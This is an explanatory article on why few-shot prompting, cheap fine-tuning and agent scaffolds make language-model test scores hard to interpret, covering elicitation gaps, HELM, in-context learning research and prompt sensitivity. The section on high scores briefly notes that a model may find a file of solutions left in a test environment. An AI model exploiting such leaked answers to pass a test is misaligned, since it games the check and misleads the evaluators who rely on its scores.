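# How few-shot learning and cheap fine-tuning complicate the evaluation of language models

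## Why is a model that adapts to new tasks hard to test?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text to follow it. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an output. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. All later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment.

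People use the finished model by writing a prompt, the text the model receives before it responds. Testers also write prompts, usually based on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the responses. They then report a score, such as the percentage of correct answers.

A model's abilities on a task can change after its developer has finished with it, because users can adapt it. Adaptation means any change that fits a pretrained model to a task. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples of the task in the prompt; a zero-shot prompt has none. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Any improvement that comes from the contents of the prompt is called in-context learning, an ability that OpenAI's GPT-3 made widely known in 2020. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a relatively small dataset, which changes its weights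 or adds new ones. Cheap forms such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) train only a small number of added weights.

### From one system per task to one model for many

Until about 2018, a group that wanted software to sort film reviews or label parts of speech usually designed and trained a system for that task alone. The group split its data into a large part for training, often a second part for choosing settings, and a held-out part for the final score. The score could still mislead if real inputs differed from the test data, but there was little doubt about which system had been tested.

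Mosbach, in *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), describes how researchers now pretrain one general model and then adapt it, with few changes, to each task. The same weights may be used in a chat program, a legal search tool and a coding assistant. A tester therefore scores a configuration, which consists of the weights together with the prompt, examples, settings, tools and surrounding software. A student who types a bare question and a company that has fine-tuned the same model on ten thousand of its own records are using different configurations, so a test of the student's may be a poor guide to how the company's performs.

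Research papers often don't report the configuration in which they tested a model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited that ability. They audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts framed their conclusions as being about "AI" in general.

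### Three things a tester may want to know

A model's score can be written as S(M, a, T), where M is the model as released, a is the adaptation, and T is the task. The task includes the test items and the marking rule. The adaptation covers everything the tester or user adds or changes, from the wording of the prompt to further training and tools.

The simplest quantity is the score of the tested configuration, S(M, a₀, T), where a₀ is the adaptation the tester happened to choose. A buyer may care more about the typical score in use, which is the average of S(M, a, T) over the adaptations people actually run, weighted by their share of use. Someone worried about misuse wants to know the best reachable score, which is the maximum of S(M, a, T) over all adaptations a within an adaptation budget B. This budget covers data, computing power, money and skill.

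Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the best performance it can reach on a task. The elicitation gap is what remains to be found after a test:

gap(B) = max S(M, a, T) over all a costing at most B, minus S(M, a₀, T)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that users can adapt a model to a set of chemistry problems in only four ways.

| Adaptation (invented example) | Cost | Score | Share of use |
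|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | $0 | 40% | 80% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | $50 | 52% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems | $800 | 70% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning plus tools and custom software | $20,000 | 85% | 0% |

A tester who asks bare questions reports a score of 40%. The typical score is 0.80 × 40 + 0.15 × 52 + 0.05 × 70, or 43.3%, so the report is about right for most buyers. With a budget of $100, the best reachable score is 52%, which is 12 points above the reported score. That gap grows to 30 points with $1,000 and 45 points with $25,000.

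Government testing bodies now draw similar distinctions. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to choose prompts and settings according to the purpose of the test. To learn whether a particular prompt works better for one model than another, testers should hold both constant. To predict performance in a product, they should imitate the product's conditions. To find the upper limit of an ability, they may need to revise the prompt over several rounds.

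### Why the budget has to be stated

Raising the budget B allows more adaptations and never lowers the best reachable score. A gap of 30 points therefore means little until the tester states the budget. If B has no limit, the adaptations include retraining the whole model on the task, and the score then depends more on the retrainer's money and data than on M.

Adapting a model takes data and access as well as money. Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab (2021), in the evaluation chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, argued that testers should count all the data that informs an adaptation, including the data they use to choose between methods. A tester who compares forty prompts on 500 labelled questions has used all 500, even if the best prompt contains only five examples and the tester reports a five-example result. They also wanted testers to count access to the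 model. Prompting requires only the ability to send text to a model, while fine-tuning requires some means of changing it, so the same budget allows different adaptations depending on whether the weights are public.

When the ability being tested is dangerous, the test should reflect the resources of whoever might misuse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one company's policy of matching its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers. The review approved of this policy but called for the company to state what those resources were and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggested adding a safety margin to test results because the developer, or outsiders who have stolen the weights, may later improve the model. A later section covers how large such improvements have been.

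### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If S(M, a, T) is high for one adaptation within budget B, the best score within that budget is at least that high. A low score shows only that one adaptation failed, and others might still succeed. To show that the model can't do the task within budget B, a tester would have to show that every adaptation within that budget fails, but there are far too many possible prompts, let alone training runs, to try them all. In practice, testers report the best score among the adaptations they tried. That score is a lower bound on the true maximum, so the gap they calculate from it is also a lower bound.

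A low score is still evidence that a model can't do a task, though a single failure with a stock prompt is very weak evidence. If a skilled team tries several methods, spends roughly what later users could spend and fails each time, it is reasonable to conclude that the model can't do the task. Even a careful team can miss an ability, however, because a popular model's users will outnumber the team and try many more prompts than it could before release.

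High scores need different checks. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found a file of solutions left in the test environment. If testers try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result, the score is also partly luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to tune prompts on part of the test, typically 70–80% of the items, and take the final score from items they have not looked at.

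### How early work dealt with the problem

Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab recognized in 2021 that the usual way of comparing systems would be a problem for foundation models, their term for large pretrained models that others adapt. They distinguished extrinsic evaluation, in which testers adapt the model to a task and score the result, from intrinsic evaluation, which aims to assess the pretrained model itself. An extrinsic score depends on both the model and its adaptation, so a good average across many benchmarks may reflect a strong model or merely careful adaptation. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) repeated the point and called for evaluations to report separately the computing resources used for the model and for its adaptation.

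Intrinsic evaluation measures how well a model predicts unseen text, so it requires no task or adaptation. But it is useful only if better prediction goes along with the abilities people care about, and Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab expected this relationship to weaken or fail for more varied abilities. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), provided some evidence that, across different model families, prediction quality on The Pile, a large collection of text, was a poor predictor of accuracy on tasks. The evidence is weaker because only some of the models had trained on The Pile.

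HELM used the same adaptation method for every model. It covered 30 models from 12 organisations, whose published results were hard to compare. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday situations, some developers had reported scores after fine-tuning and others had reported scores from prompting alone. Liang and colleagues gave every model the same plain prompts with five examples because they wanted to study the language models themselves. They also hoped to encourage models that respond to ordinary language without specially crafted wording. HELM used three sets of examples and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of a lucky choice, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes.

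Money and computing time were a practical reason to stop there. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, which required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Repeating it for each further method of adaptation would have multiplied both.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that more sophisticated prompting would produce higher scores and might change the findings. In their side experiments, OPT, a model from Meta with 175 billion weights, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible answer went into a separate prompt with no examples. When all the answers appeared together in one prompt with five examples, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing. A tester who had run only the second format would have had no reason to suspect that OPT could score so much higher. The best format also differed from model to model, so a fixed format favours the models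 that happen to suit it. HELM's ranking is a sound comparison of the models under one set of conditions, but a much less reliable ranking of what they could do.

Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues studied ordinary use in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022). They complained that reports of impressive results often relied on selected tasks, the best prompts and generous reading of the output, and so held only for "a particular way of using the models". They asked 36 volunteers to write prompts for GPT-3 on four everyday tasks: working out discounts, emailing a customer about an investment, proposing a recipe and writing a children's song. Another 34 people did the tasks unaided. The researchers took into account the quality of the results and the time spent composing prompts, extracting answers and checking them.

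GPT-3 did not save time on any task except possibly the song, where the difference was not statistically clear. Its answers were rated worse than the unaided ones on discounts and emails, and about the same on recipes and songs. Part of the problem was that a third of the email prompts left out information the model needed. The samples were small, participants rated usefulness themselves, and the model is now several generations old, so the figures don't describe current models. Still, the study measured the typical score directly and found it well below what the best demonstrations had suggested.

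### From few-shot prompts to agents at work

The usual choice of a₀ has changed since then. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, traces the change from models that had only been pretrained. These models tend to continue a text and may not answer a bare question, so testers put several solved questions first to establish the pattern. Five examples became standard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and eight for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Instruction tuning then produced models that answer questions directly. Tests still mixed few-shot and zero-shot prompts in summer 2024, but by early 2025 zero-shot prompts were the norm, and few-shot tests of post-trained models are now rare.

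Many current tests give the model a job to do, such as repairing a fault in a large program. The model works as an agent, choosing actions step by step inside a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives it tools and manages what it sees. Lambert treats the resulting score as a property of the whole system, including the hardware and the time limit. In an extreme case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one environment of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without a scaffold and 97.1% with a hand-built one. Smaller choices also affect scores. Allowing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, raised its score by 6 to 15 points.

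Testers don't yet have a standard way to record all this. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Trying several configurations has also become expensive. According to Lambert, a single thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000.

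## How does a model pick up a task from a few examples?

The following few-shot prompt for sorting film reviews has two labeled examples and one review for the model to label.

```
Review: The jokes fell flat.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I would happily watch it again.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment:
```

A pretrained model handles this prompt like any other text, by calculating what is likely to come next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. By the last layer, the list for the final colon contains information about the earlier reviews, their labels and the repeated layout. The model uses that list to calculate a probability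 for every possible next token, perhaps 90% for "negative" and 6% for "positive".

The examples change only the numbers the network computes for that prompt, not its weights, so the effect disappears when the user removes the examples.

Without the examples, a model with no post-training might continue the last line with "mixed", a star rating or another sentence of the review. The examples show which labels are allowed, what the reviews look like and how to lay out the answer. The model may also learn from them the rule that connects a review to its label. Researchers have disagreed about how much of the benefit comes from learning the rule. If the examples only point the model to a task it could already do, a few-shot score measures a latent ability, which the model doesn't show by default but does after a little adaptation. If the model learns the rule from the prompt, the score also depends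 on how well it learns.

### GPT-3's results

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, under three conditions without fine-tuning it. Zero-shot prompts contained a plain-language instruction and no examples. One-shot prompts added one example. Few-shot prompts contained as many examples as would fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens usually held 10 to 100 examples, which the researchers mostly drew at random from each task's training data.

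Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. It scored 81.5 F1 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer. Examples made a much bigger difference on some of the other tasks they tested.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
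| CoQA (questions about a passage, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions, %) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic, F1) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams, %) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word (%) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none |

The researchers also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights. Larger models generally gained more from examples, with few-shot scores across 42 benchmarks rising faster with model size than zero-shot scores. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, a fill-in-the-blank format with several examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With only one example in that format, every model did worse than with none.

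On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. It scored higher than BERT-Large, an older and much smaller Google model, which averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, but the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

Few-shot prompting failed on some tasks. On WiC, a part of SuperGLUE that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, and none worked well. GPT-3 also did poorly on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. The researchers suspected that GPT-3 struggles with such tasks because it processes text only from left to right and cannot go back to compare two passages.

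"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or recognised tasks from its training, and suggested that this varied by task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, because a page of sentence pairs is too little to learn French from. Removing stray symbols from words looked more like learning, because GPT-3 could rarely do it without examples and such puzzles are unlikely to be common in ordinary text. Memorised answers do not explain GPT-3's arithmetic. It got 80.2% of three-digit additions right with a few examples, but a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems.

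### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer which task they share. Ordinary documents have a consistent subject and form. A page of short biographies, for instance, tends to give each person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict the next word well during pretraining, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing. The same skill would let it infer the task behind a prompt's examples.

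Xie and colleagues call the hidden task a concept. The model's prediction is then an average over all possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first term in the integral is the probability of an output if a given concept is the right one. The second is the concept's posterior probability, which is its probability given the prompt. Each example shifts the posterior towards the concepts that make that example likely.

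A version with only two tasks shows the effect. Xie and colleagues use a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". The following numbers are invented. Suppose the text could come from a list of nationalities or a list of occupations, and the nationality list has a probability of 10% before any examples. The correct nationality follows a name 90% of the time in a nationality list and 10% of the time in an occupation list. After one example, the nationality list has a weight of 0.10 × 0.90 and the occupation list has a weight of 0.90 × 0.10. These weights are equal, so each list now has a probability of 50%. The probability of "Polish" is then 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10, or 50%.

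| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% |

Nothing in this calculation changes what the model knows about Marie Curie. The examples only settle which fact to give.

Prompts don't resemble natural documents, which is a difficulty for the theory. A biography, for example, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed. In their derivation, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the invented case r is about −2.2, so each further example divides the likelihood of the occupation list relative to the nationality list by about nine. The proof requires each example to provide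 more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples. When two concepts are too similar to tell apart, longer examples still reduce the error.

They also built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts and trained networks on it. The networks showed in-context learning, which depended on the concept structure in the data. But larger networks did better even when their pretraining loss (their prediction error) was the same. The theory does not explain this, because it assumes that the model has fitted its training data perfectly. It also assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those in the pretraining data, so it explains how a model recognises a task but not what happens when the task is new.

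Later evidence from language models is suggestive but weak. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), researchers gave models eight examples of a reasoning task, each with a full explanation. Examples as complex as the test question helped slightly more than simpler ones. The researchers considered this consistent with Xie and colleagues' account, but almost any theory of learning from examples would predict it.

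### Learning procedures inside the network

Other researchers have looked for procedures that a network could carry out on the prompt. The simplest is copying. An induction head, which is part of the attention mechanism, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Sentiment:" came before "negative" and "positive" earlier in the prompt, an induction head makes both labels more likely the next time "Sentiment:" appears. This helps explain how a model keeps to a format, but choosing the correct label takes something more, such as matching on meaning instead of exact wording.

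Another proposal is that attention can imitate a step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in training. Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose that a prompt contains pairs of numbers (x, y) and that the task is to find a multiplier w such that y = w·x. Start with w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

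w = η · (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

and the prediction for a new input x is therefore

w·x = η · (y₁·x₁x + y₂·x₂x + …)

The right-hand side is a sum of the example answers, each multiplied by how strongly its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer calculates this kind of sum, so the network can produce the output of a training step without changing its weights. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, the sum is 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3), which is 6, the correct answer.

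*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work in which networks approximate gradient descent or ridge regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a line. It also cites evidence that the two kinds of explanation may apply under different conditions. Networks trained on a narrow range of tasks tend to behave as if they were choosing among known tasks, while those trained on a broad range tend to behave more like a general fitting procedure.

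It is unclear how far any of this carries over to large language models, because most of the demonstrations use small networks and simple numerical problems. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) complained in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that the case for general-purpose learning in real language models was largely theoretical. Experiments that change the labels in a prompt test the question more directly.

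### Recognising a task or learning one

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones. In the film-review prompt, this would mean labelling each review positive or negative by tossing a coin. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights and scored each in two ways. The 26 datasets were all classification or multiple-choice tasks, and a prompt normally had 16 examples.

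Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. In some of the smaller models, even prompts in which every label was wrong produced better results than prompts with no examples. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the more usual scoring method. Removing the pairing of inputs with labels eliminated most or all of the benefit of the examples.

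Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed the models the possible labels, the type of input and the format. They argued that the models were not learning new tasks, if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels. They accepted that the models were learning in a broader sense, because the models adapted to the format and did better as a result. Some results differed from the average, though. On a set of financial news phrases, one model scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels than with correct ones.

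Random labels are a mild test, since about half of them are correct in a two-label task. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed every label, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. A model that relies on what it already knows will still label new reviews correctly, while one that follows the examples will reverse its answers and score well below 50%.

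Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were reversed. The original GPT-3's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing but no further. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed rule. Wei and colleagues also tested meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost little. Wei and colleagues concluded that Min and colleagues' result fairly described small models, but that larger models could learn the rule from the prompt.

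After instruction tuning, Google's PaLM models got better at learning from examples labeled "foo" and "bar", with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest model, but they became less likely to follow reversed labels. Without instruction tuning, the PaLM model that followed reversed labels most often scored only 31% against the original labels, well below guessing. No instruction-tuned version scored significantly below guessing. A model's ability to learn from a prompt therefore depends on its post-training as well as its size.

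Kossen and colleagues disagreed with parts of both studies. They measured accuracy and also the probability that a model gave to the correct label, which can fall from 95% to 60% without changing accuracy. They also tracked predictions as the number of examples grew from zero to the limit of the context window. On nine tasks, random labels nearly always made the predictions worse when the model could do the task at all. The largest model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, did worse with random labels on every task. They suggested that Min and colleagues had missed this because they looked only at accuracy, stopped at 16 examples and tested mostly small models, some of which were close to guessing.

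Kossen and colleagues tested learning on data that could not have been in the training set, using private messages between two of them. The models had to identify who wrote each message. All but one did better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt, though they may already have known in general how writing styles differ.

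They then reversed the labels, as Wei and colleagues had done. Models of various sizes learned the reversed rule to some extent, contrary to the claim that small models ignore it. But even large models stayed less certain than with normal labels, and more examples did not remove the difference. Telling the model about the reversal helped only at first. Examples near the end of the prompt also had more influence than earlier ones, which is one reason the order of examples affects scores.

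These studies suggest that examples of a familiar task mostly help a model identify which task to do, but that a sufficiently capable model can also learn a new rule from examples. Learning is harder when the rule contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. A tester who wants to know whether a model can learn from a prompt should therefore use unfamiliar tasks or arbitrary labels, because a good few-shot score on film reviews is weak evidence of that ability.

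### Hundreds or thousands of examples

The models in those experiments had room for relatively few examples. Some newer models accept several million tokens, which has made many-shot prompting possible. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, use the term for prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples. They write that, in practice, people often pick one random set and use it for every question. Processing so much text takes a lot of computation, and a fixed set lets the software store and reuse most of it. Careful selection also tends to matter less as the set grows.

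More examples do not always help. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that Google's Gemini improved steadily at classifying dialogue and at tasks that depend on knowledge as it received more examples. Extra examples did not help on two tasks that depend more on reasoning.

Small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, can even get worse with more examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of the questions on a science benchmark correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance rises, peaks and then drops sharply beyond about 900 examples, with a 14-billion-weight model holding up better than one half its size. A tester therefore can't find the best few-shot score by simply filling the context window. These results don't establish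 whether the largest current models also have a peak, or where it lies.

Correctly labeled examples can also lower accuracy because of what they have in common. Qiu and colleagues rewrote film-review examples with negations, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", labeled them correctly as "negative", and tested models on ordinary reviews. As the share of rewritten examples in a 32-example prompt increased, accuracy fell, in some cases below the zero-shot score. The effect was stronger in smaller models but also appeared in recent model families. Their explanation, which is close to that of Xie and colleagues, is that the examples are evidence about the kind of input to expect as well as about the task, so a prompt full of negations suggests that apparent praise is usually reversed.

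### Examples and reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reasoning model, states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It recommends that users instead describe the problem directly and specify the output format. However, DeepSeek used prompts with three examples to obtain R1's reported score on the DROP benchmark.

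Examples do not always make DeepSeek-R1 perform worse. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. The boundary between four and five stars is partly a matter of convention, and examples are a good way to convey it.

Worked examples can make reasoning models worse at mathematics. Older benchmark examples often contain short solutions written for weaker models, which might lower a reasoning model's accuracy. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with long, high-quality solutions generated by R1. For each question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. All five reasoning models they tested still got worse. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example reduced accuracy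 by roughly 6–16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples reduced it by a smaller 4–8%.

Wang and colleagues identified two causes. First, when an example resembled the question, models copied steps that did not apply. For instance, one model took a grouping trick from an example about the digits 1 to 8 and wrongly used it on a question about divisibility by 22. Second, models failed to draw a useful general method from an example and apply it. Performance partly recovered when the researchers let a model reason with the example present, then removed the example before the model answered. A more elaborate procedure, in which the model first wrote out what the example and the question had in common, raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%.

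The result also counts against a simple version of the gradient-descent account. Two of the models had already been trained on R1's solutions, so if examples in a prompt act like a little more training, more solutions of the same kind should not have caused large losses.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 example problems with worked reasoning. Reasoning models generally improved as the number of examples grew, but ordinary instruction-tuned models were unstable and often got worse, including one with 70 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B went from 66.18% on geometry problems with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128, and generated about 24% fewer reasoning tokens. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 65.76% with the same 128 examples.

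Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers chose their examples. Wang and colleagues retrieved the most similar problems. Chung and colleagues found that this strategy worked for sorting banking queries, but on reasoning tasks, where similar-looking questions can need different methods, it did worse than choosing the least similar problems or not selecting at all. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew, whereas in classification it usually matters less. The geometry gain compares 128 examples with 16, so it doesn't show how much better the model did than with none.

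Current evidence doesn't support a general rule for or against including examples when testing reasoning models. Examples are most likely to help when the task has conventions or a structure that a short instruction can't easily convey, and most likely to hurt when the model can already solve the problem and the example suggests the wrong method. For a tester who wants the best reachable score, it is safer to run the test both with and without examples.

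Some of the clearest gains from few-shot examples still come on unfamiliar tasks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid and gave models a list of the fruits met on a random walk across it. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Earlier work had found that models could form an internal map of such a grid but failed to use it. Each few-shot example was another complete puzzle with the fruits in different places, so copying an answer did not help. The examples raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. In three Qwen3 models, the gains gradually levelled off as the number of examples rose to 32.

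Matsutani and colleagues also examined the internal calculations of several open-weight models. They could recover the layout of the grid about equally well with and without examples, but the examples changed where the network held this information and how much its answers depended on it. Erasing the information hurt the few-shot answers more than the zero-shot ones. In the zero-shot condition, the models' internal calculations contained the map they needed, but the models still gave the wrong answer.

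## How much do the prompt and examples change a score?

A tester who has chosen four examples for a film-review prompt can put them in 24 orders. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 with a 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so in practice nobody tests them all.

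Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to the model's biases towards certain labels. The model was more likely to answer with labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. Given three positive examples followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. It was also more likely to answer with words common in its pretraining data. On a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

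To measure a prompt's bias, they replaced the review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative. After one pair of examples, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review, with the same examples, gets 55% for "positive" and 45% for "negative". The corrected scores are 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes to "negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, depending on the task and model. This suggests that a model could often tell good reviews from bad ones even when a badly ordered prompt left its accuracy near 50%.

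Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that the correction raised scores but that they still varied widely from one order to another. Good orders also failed to carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. When they ranked all 24 orders by score for two sizes of GPT-3, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Across orders, the largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective from objective sentences.

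In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the layout, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after "Passage". They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the differences.

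Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different layout. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a tester who used only one layout would have had good evidence for a ranking that another layout contradicted.

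### Few-shot scores that used undeclared data

Since prompts made so much difference, researchers often compared several on a large set of labeled questions and reported the best result as "few-shot", without counting those questions among the examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much this extra data had helped. In "true few-shot learning", as they define it, the declared examples are the only labeled data available for any decision, including the choice of prompt.

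Perez and colleagues gave nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion weights, incomplete facts such as "The birthplace of Dante was". For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had about 12 candidate wordings and five examples. They tried two ways to choose a wording without more data. In cross-validation, the tester puts four examples in the prompt, checks the probability the model gives the correct answer to the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been left out once. The tester then picks the wording with the best average. In the second method, the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

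On average, both methods chose wordings that scored 5–7 points below the best one, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. It also had roughly a 27% chance of choosing a wording that scored about 13% below the average one. On the smaller models, raising the number of examples to 40 did not clearly help.

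The same problem affected fine-tuning on small datasets. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, fine-tuned a model on 32 examples, but its developers had used additional labeled examples to choose the training settings. When Perez and colleagues chose the settings using only those 32 examples, performance fell by 2–10%, depending on the task. ADAPET's average score dropped below those of two older methods it had seemed to beat, although the older methods were scored with settings chosen by their own developers.

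The higher scores can still be valid, because a user with a few hundred labeled questions can find a good prompt and benefit from it. But that user has more than five examples to adapt the model with, and could also have used the extra data for fine-tuning.

### How much of the best score is luck?

Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its accuracy on the test examples themselves, so part of its 5–7 point lead may have been luck. To see how large this effect can be, suppose ten equally good prompts would each score 70% on an unlimited supply of questions. On the test, each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, so it typically lands about 3 points above or below 70%.

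If the ten errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of them will on average be 1.54 standard errors above zero. The best measured score will therefore be too high by

1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points

and the tester will report about 74.6% for a prompt that is no better than the other nine. On new questions it will score 70% on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 1.7 points for two prompts to 7.5 points for a hundred.

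The errors are rarely fully independent, because testers usually give every prompt the same questions, and an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. Correlated errors reduce the excess. A correlation of 0.75, for example, halves it to 2.3 points.

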